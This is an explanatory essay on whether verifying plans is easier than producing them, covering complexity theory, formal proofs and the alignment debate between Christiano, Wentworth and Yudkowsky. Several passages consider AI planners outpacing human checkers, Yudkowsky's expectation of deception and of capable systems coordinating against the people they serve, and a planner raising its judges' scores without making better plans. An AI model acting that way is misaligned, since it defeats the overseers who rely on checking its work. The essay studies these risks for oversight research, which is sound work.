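# Is Checking a Plan Easier Than Making One When Its Consequences Are Uncertain?

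## What it means to check a plan

A plan is a proposed course of action, fixed or conditional on what happens, meant to achieve a stated goal in the world. Checking a plan means deciding whether to accept it, usually before anyone has carried it out. In mathematics and computing, checking a finished answer often takes far less effort than finding it, and researchers call this difference the verification-generation gap. Many people expect the same gap for plans. Others doubt it, because whether a plan is right depends on its effects, which the checker has to predict, test or put bounds on.

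Checking a plan is easier than making one if it takes less work. It is easy enough if the available checker can do it reliably with the resources at hand. A referee who needs a year to check a proof that took ten years to find has the easier job, but can't help someone who must decide within a week. Checking can also be easy enough without being easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, as the AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, but any computer can do either in an instant.

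What a checker needs depends heavily on the object. For a filled-in Sudoku, the checker needs the printed clues and the rules. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain the digits 1 to 9 once, so checking them takes 27 quick inspections, however long the solver took to fill in the grid.

A formal proof is an argument with every step written in a language strict enough for a machine to follow. Checking one requires a proof-checking program and an exact statement of the theorem. Lean is one such language, and its checkers can verify arguments that no person could read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and the organisations that maintain Lean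 and its mathematical library certified it in a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs then checked the proof.

Checking a program requires a specification, an explicit statement of what the program must do. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly see that it works. The layperson relies on an unwritten specification (pages load, photographs appear), and a few minutes of clicking will not expose a fault that occurs only under heavy load or attack. Thorough tests written in advance make the check quick and can catch more faults.

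Suppose that 100,000 cars enter a city's centre each weekday, and the council proposes to charge drivers five euros a day to cut that number by a fifth, to 80,000, within a year. The plan meets its goal if one driver in four gives up the trip, which leaves 75,000 entries, but fails if only one in ten does, which leaves 90,000. This arithmetic is easy, but the plan doesn't include the share of drivers who will give up the trip. The checker has to estimate it using a model of how people respond, which depends on whether the buses have room for them, whether employers refund the charge, and whether emptier streets attract other drivers. A world model here is whatever a planner or checker uses to predict what follows from an action, such as a set of equations, a simulator or a transport officer's experience.

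### P, NP and witnesses

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, precisely defines the difference between finding and checking. Theorists call a method quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a witness, a piece of extra information that lets a computer confirm the answer quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem quickly can ignore the witness.

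Suppose the question is whether 10,403 has a factor between 2 and 102. Someone working by hand might try the primes in order and would succeed only at the twenty-sixth, 101. With 101 supplied as a witness, one division confirms that 10,403 is 101 × 103. The imbalance grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-digit primes by the schoolbook method takes about a million one-digit multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly, while trying primes in order on the product could take more than 10<sup>990</sup> divisions. Faster methods exist, but no published one comes close to closing the gap. John D. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, calls recovering two primes of that size practically impossible. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor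 a 270-digit number in September 2026 by coordinating computing capacity, without a new algorithm.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, though. The gap in this example reflects the methods known so far, and similar gaps have closed before. Computer scientists had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts how three researchers in Kanpur showed in 2002 that it is also in P.

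"P is not NP" is the conjecture that at least one problem in NP lies outside P, meaning that a computer can check a witness quickly but no method solves every case quickly. Most theorists believe the conjecture, but it was still unproved on 24 November 2026, when the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in it at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Even if P differs from NP, little follows for plans. The conjecture concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases people meet may be much easier. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables makes a logical formula true. In an interview reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Ryan Williams of MIT says that computers solve this problem "all the time in practice". The conjecture also doesn't specify how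 much harder it is to find a solution than to check one. A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, held that the work needed for the hardest formulas must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that one of its models had refuted this hypothesis, as Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports, and Aaronson now counts it as refuted. P may still differ from NP, but by less than many theorists had assumed.

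A more basic limit is that NP, by definition, includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. If P is not NP, then some of these problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, but this implies nothing about whether checking is easy for other problems. No one knows of a short witness that would let a computer confirm that the charging scheme will reduce traffic. Even a checker with a perfect model, one that gave the right odds for every possible future, might have to determine whether the plan succeeds in more than half of an enormous number of cases. Problems of this kind belong to a class called PP, which theorists believe to be much harder than NP.

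It is also usually easier to show that a plan has a flaw than to show that it has none. One scenario in which the buses overflow and drivers return to their cars shows that the plan can fail. Accepting the plan often means claiming that no likely scenario of that sort exists, and Cook points out that the absence of a solution is typically harder to prove than its presence, because it is hard to know when one has searched enough. For some problems, this kind of proof is easier. Linear programming, a standard method for allocating resources at least cost, yields a certificate that its answer is the best possible, so a phone may be able to verify what a large computer found. The certificate applies only to the costs the planner entered, which may be wrong.

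### Proofs with and without a formal version

An OpenAI release in October 2026 shows the value of a witness. On the 6th, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs and warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain issues, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version.

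Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in two others that depended on it. The company also revised fourteen more. In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own internal audit found the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), drawing on Scientific American, credits experts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to prove correct or repairable, but he worries about the part not verified in Lean and expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

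Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November, several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, but none with a certificate had. The comparison wasn't controlled, because nobody chose at random which results to formalise, and a few weeks is a short time to find mistakes. Aaronson also recalls bugs in Lean's core that have allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Still, machines checked the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis in a day, whereas experts usually need months or years to review a major result.

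Producing the witness takes work. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's account, its model spent about 88 hours on the solution and then 17 hours on formalisation and verification. The second stage added roughly a fifth to the time spent finding the answer, and it spares every later reader most of the work of checking it.

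A planner could likewise attach enough to a plan to make part of it quick to check. The council could publish its data, its assumptions and every step from the assumptions to the forecast, and a machine could confirm the steps. But formalisation works for a theorem because everything that bears on its truth can go into the file. A Lean version of the charging plan would certify that traffic falls by a fifth if one driver in four gives up the trip, while leaving open whether one in four will.

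### Specification, model and purpose

People who ask whether a plan is "right" may be asking whether it meets its specification, whether the model behind it fits the world, or whether the result will be what they wanted. Engineers call the first check verification. The other two are part of validation, which means checking whether the specification and the model fit the world and the need.

The charging plan shows how they can differ. Suppose the specification caps the charge at five euros, exempts ambulances and requires a one-fifth cut in cars entering the centre. Anyone can confirm the cap and the exemption by reading the plan, but the cut is an effect of the plan, so the checker needs a model to verify it. If that model comes from a city with better trains, the plan may pass the check but fail to achieve the cut. Even if car traffic does fall by a fifth, residents may realise that they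 wanted cleaner air and that lorries are still polluting it.

The last disappointment also occurs in mathematics. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the Navier-Stokes proof to be technically correct but complained that they had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his own field and considered only seven relevant. Pure mathematics does not, however, have the problem of whether a model fits the world. A theorem about the equations of fluid flow holds whether or not any real fluid obeys them, but an engineer who uses those equations to plan a dam has to care whether the water does. The dispute over plans is mostly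 about whether the model fits the world and, when the specification concerns an effect such as the cut in traffic, whether the plan meets the specification.

### Which kind of gap would a plan have?

Plans fit badly into a classification of verification-generation gaps that comes from work on language models. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes at least three kinds. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. For example, a model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it answers the open question. A computational gap occurs in puzzles, and the paper traces it to the distinction between P and NP. The paper calls generation "provably harder" for many such problems, which is too strong because P ≠ NP remains unproved. An aesthetic gap appears when someone can recognise great prose but not write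 it, and no objective measurement settles whose judgement is right.

Each covers part of the charging plan. Fitting the toll points to a street map within a budget is a computational task. The number of cars that enter the centre today is a matter of fact, and an experienced official's sense that a scheme looks sound resembles aesthetic judgement. The central claim, that the charge will cut traffic by a fifth, belongs to none of them. It differs from a recorded fact because the event has not happened, and from a puzzle because the rules are partly unknown. Unlike the beauty of a poem, the change in traffic can be measured, but only after the city has acted, and even then someone must work out how much of it the charge caused.

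The paper's experiments concern the factual kind of checking. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When the training data then changed the answer, the models gave the new one but still confirmed the old one as well. So a checker may approve a plan based on outdated facts even if it would give the current ones when asked directly. However, the experiments didn't involve plans or predictions of effects.

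Their way of scoring a checker does carry over. If a share α of the candidates is wrong, a checker that always returns the more common verdict is right with probability max(α, 1 − α), and they subtract that amount from a checker's accuracy. Where nine plans in ten are sound, an official who approves everything is right 90% of the time but earns no credit. The kind of error also matters. A checker rejects "the capital of France is Banana" more easily than "the capital of France is London", and a competent planner's bad plans will mostly contain plausible errors like the second.

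Some proposals seem harder to check than to make. Wei offers a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to state and years to verify across a population. He also lists what makes a task easy to verify in a way that suits AI training: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. A city could agree to rank schemes by the traffic count, but it would still wait months for each result, it has only one city centre to test them in, and fuel prices and the weather would blur the results. Wei's comparison is a little unfair to planners, since stating a diet is much less work than designing a good one, and a careful designer would have to do much of the same research as the checker. The difference in work is therefore smaller than in the diet example, but there is no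 obvious reason why checking should take less work than designing.

Wei expects AI to improve fastest on tasks that are easy to verify. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote after the Riemann proof that progress on tasks with automatic evaluation does not transfer to tasks that need real-world experiments. If both are right, a system might soon produce excellent toll schemes for a given traffic model without establishing whether the model is any good.

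That possibility matters for designs in which one system proposes plans and others judge them, such as Eric Drexler's open agency model. Splitting the work protects whoever must live with the plan only if the judges can tell good plans from bad ones with the time, data and models they have. If they cannot, then even with judges in place, the people choosing a plan must either rely on the planner's competence or try the plan and see what happens.

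## The dispute over whether checking stays easier

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He thinks judges can usually tell good work from bad, and with far less effort than the work took. He said so in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky had argued that people could not check the decisive plans of a very capable AI. Christiano wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

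When asked for examples, he said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. In his view, seeing that general relativity explains the known phenomena is also easier than inventing it, and checking what the Large Hadron Collider shows is easier than building the collider. Someone who can run experiments on a new graphics chip can tell whether it works without knowing how to make one. The same goes for software, if the checker can use the program, ask its author what they did and why, and get good tests with it.

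Some of these checkers get help from tests and explanations, which work much like witnesses, and Christiano adds that readers of machine-learning papers often need replications or the code as well. Nearly all the examples also concern things that already exist. Unlike a chip, a charging scheme can't be switched on before the city has adopted it. Christiano's closest example to a plan is a design and manufacturing process for a chip that no one has yet made. He thinks checking is easier there too, but says he has less first-hand experience of it.

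In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested why the gap might be so common. Reviewers miss many of the bugs in a large program, but they can quickly confirm a bug if someone points out the faulty line and an input that triggers it. An assistant that looks for flaws could therefore help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. When Leike's team tried this with summaries of texts, people found more flaws if they had critiques written by a language model, though he described the effect as still fairly subtle. He hopes to repeat the step by having assistants help people check other assistants, but nobody yet knows how to tell when to trust an assistant on a task its user can't check.

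Some flaws in a plan fit Leike's description. If a critic of the charging scheme says that the morning buses from the north are already full, an official can go and count passengers. But the claim that employers will refund the charge is another forecast for the official to check. Leike was unsure about plans of this kind. When the discussion turned to economic policy, he said he didn't know whether anyone had a good system for working out which policies are good.

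Preparation can make checking easier. Wei points out that an answer key makes it trivial to check the answer to a competition problem, while a list of famous Dutch footballers is only a partial help in checking an answer to "name a Dutch footballer", because it leaves many out. A council could survey its drivers once and use the results to judge every scheme it receives that year, but the survey would record what drivers say they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

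John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected to Christiano's examples, arguing that in many fields most of the work is knowing which questions to ask. Someone who can't program may see that a program runs, but won't think to ask whether another programmer could understand or modify it later. On this view, a checker who lacks the planner's expertise approves flawed plans because they look at the wrong things, as well as working more slowly. Experts can also approve flawed work. Another participant in the exchange recalled Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours suffice for any map, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before one of them found the error.

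### Consequences that nobody can foresee

Yudkowsky's argument is about plans from the start. In item 29 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, which MIRI published in 2022, he observes that an AI's outputs have their real consequences only after passing through a huge domain that people partly know, the real world. He concludes that people can't tell by inspecting the outputs whether those consequences will be good. In the neighboring items, he argues that a planner smarter than its checkers searches options that they don't, and that they can't see everything that would follow from its choice. He adds that its most valuable plans will depend on facts that people lack, since otherwise they could have made the plans themselves. The argument doesn't require the planner to lie, although Yudkowsky expects deception as well.

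Yudkowsky compares the checkers to people in the thirteenth century who see the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physical laws they don't know, but they could build the machine and feel the air. The comparison therefore supports his conclusion only for plans that people must judge before any trial. He has such a plan in mind, which he calls a pivotal act. This is a single use of AI large enough to prevent anyone else from building a system that destroys the world.

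Christiano argues that safety does not depend on one such act, because many smaller contributions could reduce the danger and people could check these as they check other research. But he concedes that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, and he expects that with powerful AI they will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead.

Yudkowsky's inference from the planner's superior knowledge also has a gap, because a fact can be hard to discover but easy to confirm, such as the fact that 101 is a factor of 10,403. If a planner predicts that drivers will give up their trips, and bases this on a survey that everyone else has overlooked, it can hand over the survey. The argument is strongest when the planner relies on a general sense of how a city behaves, built up from thousands of cases, because it can't hand that over in a form that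 anyone can quickly check.

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* divides tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug among many systems. Several models propose plans, and independent critics compare them. A badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a deadline, while monitors watch the results so that people can revise the plan. A council working this way might charge drivers two euros to cross one bridge for a month and count the cars before deciding whether to extend the charge to the rest of the centre.

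Critics add more when they make different mistakes. If five critics each independently miss a flaw half the time, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If all five learned from the same traffic data, they may miss it together. Yudkowsky raises the more extreme possibility that sufficiently capable systems would coordinate with each other against the people they serve. One reader of Drexler's proposal worried that the parts of such an organisation would compete for larger budgets even if each meant well.

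Having many proposals also lets a judge compare plans instead of certifying one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested this on short fiction in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They had a small language model write several stories from the same prompt, compare every pair and pick the best. They measured the benefit as the average quality of the pick minus that of a single story. When a stronger model judged quality, the pick beat a single story more than half the time even with only two stories to choose from, and the advantage grew with the number of stories.

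This gap in quality is little evidence about effort, because picking one of eight stories by this method takes eight attempts and 28 comparisons. The best of eight charging schemes might also miss its target. In a further experiment, Motwani and colleagues trained a model against a fixed list of criteria. Its scores kept rising, but a separate evaluation showed no consistent improvement in the stories. A planner that learns from its judges' verdicts could likewise earn higher scores without making better plans, even with no intention to deceive them.

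### The program that may never halt

Wentworth thinks the belief that checking is generally easier comes from studying problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. To show that checking can be harder than making, he gives the example of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy to do, since a single line that prints a word is enough. But no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

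Christiano replied that this compares making an easy case with judging a hard one. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can make a twelve-inch pile without measuring it carefully, but checking one of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a definition of "tall". The customer can instead ask for a taller pile. Similarly, suppose the task is to write a program that halts, and someone submits one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. The checker can reject it and ask for a program that obviously halts. Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to other questions about what programs do, does not rule this out.

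Another participant defended the gap more formally. A checker can ignore the submission and solve the problem itself, so if any valid way of checking counts, checking the answer to a yes-or-no question never has to take more work than finding it. A council, for example, could throw away the consultant's scheme and design its own. This limits the work of checking only for a council that can design a scheme, and the council still would not know whether the consultant's scheme was any good.

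Sending back doubtful cases works less well for plans than for piles of sand. Making a pile clearly tall enough needs only a little more sand. A council that wants to be sure of removing a fifth of the cars could charge fifty euros instead of five. That would make the reduction much more believable, but the higher charge might also empty the shops. Making one effect obvious can put other goals at risk, and there may be no plan that obviously meets all of them.

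Wentworth answered that a checker must rule out every flaw, including flaws that make a bad submission look so good that the checker accepts it. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. He said that a reasonable chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful.

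He also applied the gap to checking itself. Showing that a program has no security hole is very hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy, so a checker can ask other people or AI systems to look for holes. Debate between AI systems, with a human as judge, builds on the same idea. Another reader doubted that this would work, because people could keep reporting and fixing problems without ever having good reason to believe that none remain. Fixing one problem can also worsen another, as when a medical test can be made to miss fewer sick people only by wrongly flagging more healthy ones.

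Christiano asked for an example of a software vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after someone has explained it. Wentworth replied that people would usually fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any proves little. He thought the unreliability of juries suggested that ordinary people often can't verify a correct criticism of a lawyer's argument. Another participant replied that juries may go wrong for other reasons. Christiano thought researchers could investigate the question by looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, they can settle a disputed claim by carrying out the attack. He had looked at some entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

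Software is a favourable example for Christiano's side of this exchange, because an attacker can demonstrate a security hole on a copy of the system even if the checker can't follow the explanation. A critic who predicts that drivers will return to the city centre after six months can't demonstrate this the same way, because there is no copy of the city to test it on.

### Choosing a refrigerator

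In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Christiano to their different views of how easy checking is. He guessed that careful research on any of the things around his house, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, would usually reveal a defect that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. Buyers don't know to look for these defects, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate research to AI to have the same problem.

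Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that a refrigerator with hidden defects counts only against the view that checking is easy. It would count against Christiano's view, that checking is easier than making, only if the buyer could build a better refrigerator more easily than notice the defects. Mark Xu, who also defended Christiano's side, thought the post described Christiano's views poorly and mentioned that Christiano considers it hard to tell whether someone is good at their job. Wentworth replied to Xu that a single property people can't check can be enough to prevent delegation if their survival depends on it.

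When a reader asked whether he expected advanced AI to solve problems outside NP, Wentworth said that most real-world problems are outside NP, such as choosing the refrigerator that best fits his long-term values. To put that problem in NP, he would need a precise test that only the best refrigerator passes. He has no idea how to write one, even with a perfect simulation of himself, because neither his stated wants nor his choices exactly match his values. A formal proof wouldn't help either, since he couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about his values.

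Another reader replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem, so it can't be classified as inside or outside NP. The reader contrasted it with counting the assignments of true and false that satisfy a logical formula. Theorists believe that answers to this counting problem are hard to check, but anyone can describe a method that would work given enough time: try every assignment and count the ones that satisfy the formula. Nobody can describe such a method for choosing a refrigerator. And if someone had a formula that quickly scored each refrigerator, the problem would be easy to solve as well as to check, because the buyer could score them all and take the best.

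The objection is correct about complexity theory, but it doesn't make the buyer's job easier, because the buyer lacks a specification and more computing power won't supply one. The charging scheme has a clear test, "80,000 cars or fewer within a year", but its checker lacks a reliable model of the drivers.

Wentworth gives another example that is closer to planning. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which works only if every part does. The product fails at launch, and one worker can't tell, even in hindsight, whether he did his own job properly. If each worker gets the part right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the product fails about 63% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that this worker made a mistake from 1% to only about 1.6%. A city that changes its bus routes, parking fees and tolls in the same month will have a similar problem working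 out which of them went wrong.

The answer may also depend on how much of a plan the checker sees. One programmer in the discussion under Wentworth's post said he can review a colleague's finished feature much faster than he could write it, but gets lost if the colleague takes over halfway through. It is harder to judge whether the feature was worth building at all, and for that he would want to know the whole project and preferably run it himself.

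### The air-conditioner test

Wentworth and Christiano had already tested a disagreement of this kind in 2022, on a portable air conditioner. The machine stands inside the room and expels heat through a window. A two-hose model draws in outdoor air, heats it and blows it back out. A one-hose model uses air from the room instead, and as that air leaves, warm outdoor air leaks in through gaps elsewhere in the building. Wentworth believed this made one-hose models far worse, and that buyers noticed the cool air in front of the machine but not the leak.

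Christiano thought the difference was modest. He estimated the share of cooling lost to the leak as (outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside), where each term is a temperature. The air that leaves carries away heat in proportion to the denominator, and the air that replaces it brings in heat in proportion to the numerator. With 90°F outside, 80°F inside and exhaust at 130°F, the loss is 10/50, or 20%. Using official efficiency ratings and a product test by the review site Wirecutter, he also put the loss at 25–30%. Eliminating a 25% loss would increase cooling by 33%, from 75% of its full value to 100%, and eliminating a 30% loss would increase it by 43%.

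On 21 April 2022 Wentworth published his predictions and method in *Preregistration*. He would add a second hose, made of cardboard, to his one-hose machine, run it on a hot day, and compare how much cooler the room became than the outdoors with one hose and with two. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and his best guess was that the difference would double. Christiano predicted an increase of 33–43%. *Preregistration* also reports weaknesses in the existing evidence. Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine, and the official rating gave 80% of its weight to conditions only 3°F hotter outdoors than indoors, where the leak would hardly matter.

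Wentworth reported the outcome two months later in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). The table shows how much cooler the room was than the outdoors.

| Fan speed | One hose | Two hoses | Gain from second hose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

Both men had predicted too large a gain. But with the machine switched off, the room was 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors, perhaps because it warmed slowly or because neighbouring rooms kept it cool. The air conditioner therefore did not cause most of the difference in the table. Wentworth then compared the indoor temperatures with those in the switched-off run. On the high setting, the machine had cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, roughly the factor of two he had originally guessed.

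He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he hadn't preregistered it. Another reason for caution is that he made the switched-off run in the evening, when it was cooler outside, which makes the second hose look more effective than it was. Subtracting 13.1°F from each temperature in the table roughly corrects for this and gives gains of about 28% on low and just over 60% on high. Depending on the analysis, the same afternoon's readings support a gain of anywhere from 10% to 100%. One reader with experience of such measurements added that each run should have lasted more than a day, because buildings take about that long to respond to a change in heating or cooling.

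Christiano initially stood by his estimate of 25–30% for typical use, but then found that two errors in it had cancelled out. He had assumed too high a temperature for the exhaust air, and another reader pointed out that he had overlooked an effect of the building's ordinary air leakage that roughly halved the loss. After humidity also came up, he raised his estimate to 35–40%. By his own conversion, that means a gain of 54–67% from the second hose, above Wentworth's threshold. He connected the episode to his view that checking is easier, since he hadn't thought of the leakage effect himself but could see that it mattered once someone raised it. Wentworth similarly came to accept Christiano's formula after others explained the reasoning behind it.

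Measuring the gain didn't settle whether one-hose machines are a bad product. Wentworth noted that a hose costs at most $20 and the machine $300–500, so even a 30% gain would justify buying the extra hose. An engineer who had worked on consumer products replied that the one-hose machine had cooled the room to a comfortable temperature, and that a cheap two-hose model might lose out to both simpler and better-designed rivals. A reader in the Netherlands, where people may need an air conditioner for only a few days a year, looked at 694 models on a large shopping site and found three with two hoses. Wentworth's defenders could answer that Dutch buyers haven't noticed the defect either.

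One test of one machine in one bedroom can't show how common hidden defects are. Wentworth had said beforehand that he picked the example to suit his case, so a win would be weak evidence for his general view and a loss would be stronger evidence against it. The result was neither a clear win nor a clear loss. The test does show that checking may be too hard for an ordinary buyer. Two careful people had a working machine and well-understood physics, and chose their measure in advance, yet the measure didn't isolate the effect they cared about. A council counting cars after introducing a charge could easily make the same mistake. The test doesn't show that checking is harder than making, since a few thermometers and a cardboard tube cost far less than developing an air conditioner.

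### What evidence could separate the sides

Christiano's opponents can accept that many flaws are easy to confirm once someone has named them, and neither side claims that checkers catch everything. They disagree about how often flaws in plans are easy to confirm. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers a correct criticism of a plan and measuring how long they take to confirm it and how much expertise they need. Christiano and Leike are right about that kind of plan if reviewers can confirm in an afternoon a flaw in a plan that took a year to write, and Wentworth is right if reviewers have to repeat most of the planner's research.

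Leike and Wentworth also disagree about whether anyone will identify the flaw. Leike proposes a randomised trial in which evaluators, with or without an assistant, look for flaws in either a real answer or a copy with a flaw added. The method would work for plans too, but it tests only for flaws that the researchers thought to add. Wentworth is most worried about flaws that nobody thinks of, and evidence about those has to come from plans that passed review and then failed.

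Yudkowsky's claim about consequences implies that reviewers will predict the effects of plans poorly, especially plans unlike anything people have tried. To test this, reviewers could record their predictions before a trial begins, and researchers could score them against the outcome and compare that score with what a reviewer would get by always approving. Drexler's proposal also requires that the results of small early steps resemble those of the full plan closely enough, and arrive soon enough, for people to change course.

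Some of the disagreement would remain after all of these measurements, because it concerns how much failure people can tolerate. If ten plans in a hundred are bad and a checker catches eight of them, two bad plans go ahead. A city council might accept that rate for road charges, since it can repeal one that fails. Wentworth and Yudkowsky, however, are thinking of plans whose failure nobody could undo.

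## Theory: the computational cost of evaluating a plan under uncertainty

Computer scientists who study planning usually describe a small world in full, then ask how much work it takes to find a plan in it or to check one. In the simplest version, classical planning, the planner knows the exact starting state and every action has one known effect. The description lists yes-or-no facts, such as "the door is open", and gives their starting values. It also specifies which facts make up the goal and which actions are available. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it changes.

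Checking a plan in such a world is routine. The program VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) goes through the actions in order, confirming that each one's preconditions hold and then updating the facts. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds. Only one sequence of states is possible, so the work grows in proportion to the number of steps. The organisers of an international planning competition used VAL to check several thousand plans.

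Finding a plan is much harder in general. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. It contains both NP and PP. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

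Bylander shows that the search needs little memory by repeatedly halving the plan. Suppose a computer must determine whether a plan of up to a billion steps leads from the start to the goal. It tries every possible halfway state, and for each one checks whether at most half a billion steps can lead there from the start, and at most another half a billion from there to the goal. It checks each half the same way, and after about thirty halvings it only has to check whether a single action connects two states. The computer never stores more than a few dozen states at once, but the search may take an extremely long time.

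Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete even when each action has only two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, but *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it belongs to NP. It would if every solvable case had a reasonably short plan, because that plan could serve as the witness.

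A plan can be so long that checking it is slow. Moving a tower of thirty discs in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes 2<sup>30</sup> − 1 moves, just over a billion, so checking one move a second would take 34 years. If plans can be no longer than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, finding one is NP-complete and checking one is quick. Classical planning with this limit therefore has the same gap between finding and checking as other NP-complete problems.

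Some additional requirements make checking harder even without uncertainty. VAL also handles quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery, and for these it isn't enough to check the start and end of each action. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition requiring t<sup>4</sup> − 3t + 1 to stay above zero from time t = 0 to t = 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. VAL must determine whether the curve crosses zero in between, so it can handle only curves for which it can do this reliably.

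Checking that a plan is the best one can require solving the planner's problem. Bylander gives the example of rearranging stacks of toy blocks. It is easy to find a plan that works, because one can put every block on the table and rebuild the stacks from the bottom up, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem in NP. *ProtoReasoning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used VAL to check whether plans written by a language model worked, but needed a separate planning program to find the lowest possible cost and check whether a working plan was also a lowest-cost one.

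In hierarchical planning, a plan must also follow approved procedures for breaking a large task into smaller ones. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* shows that checking such a plan is NP-complete, even if the checker already has a sequence of steps that can run from start to finish. The checker must search for a way to fit the steps to the procedures, unless the planner supplies the breakdown as a witness. Jensen and Schwarzentruber show that checking is PSPACE-hard when a plan depends on what several agents know.

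### Adding up the possible futures

Now suppose that an action can have several effects, each with a known probability. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, define the value of a plan as the probability that it reaches the goal. Write t(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. A path is one possible sequence of states, and its probability is the product of these numbers along the way:

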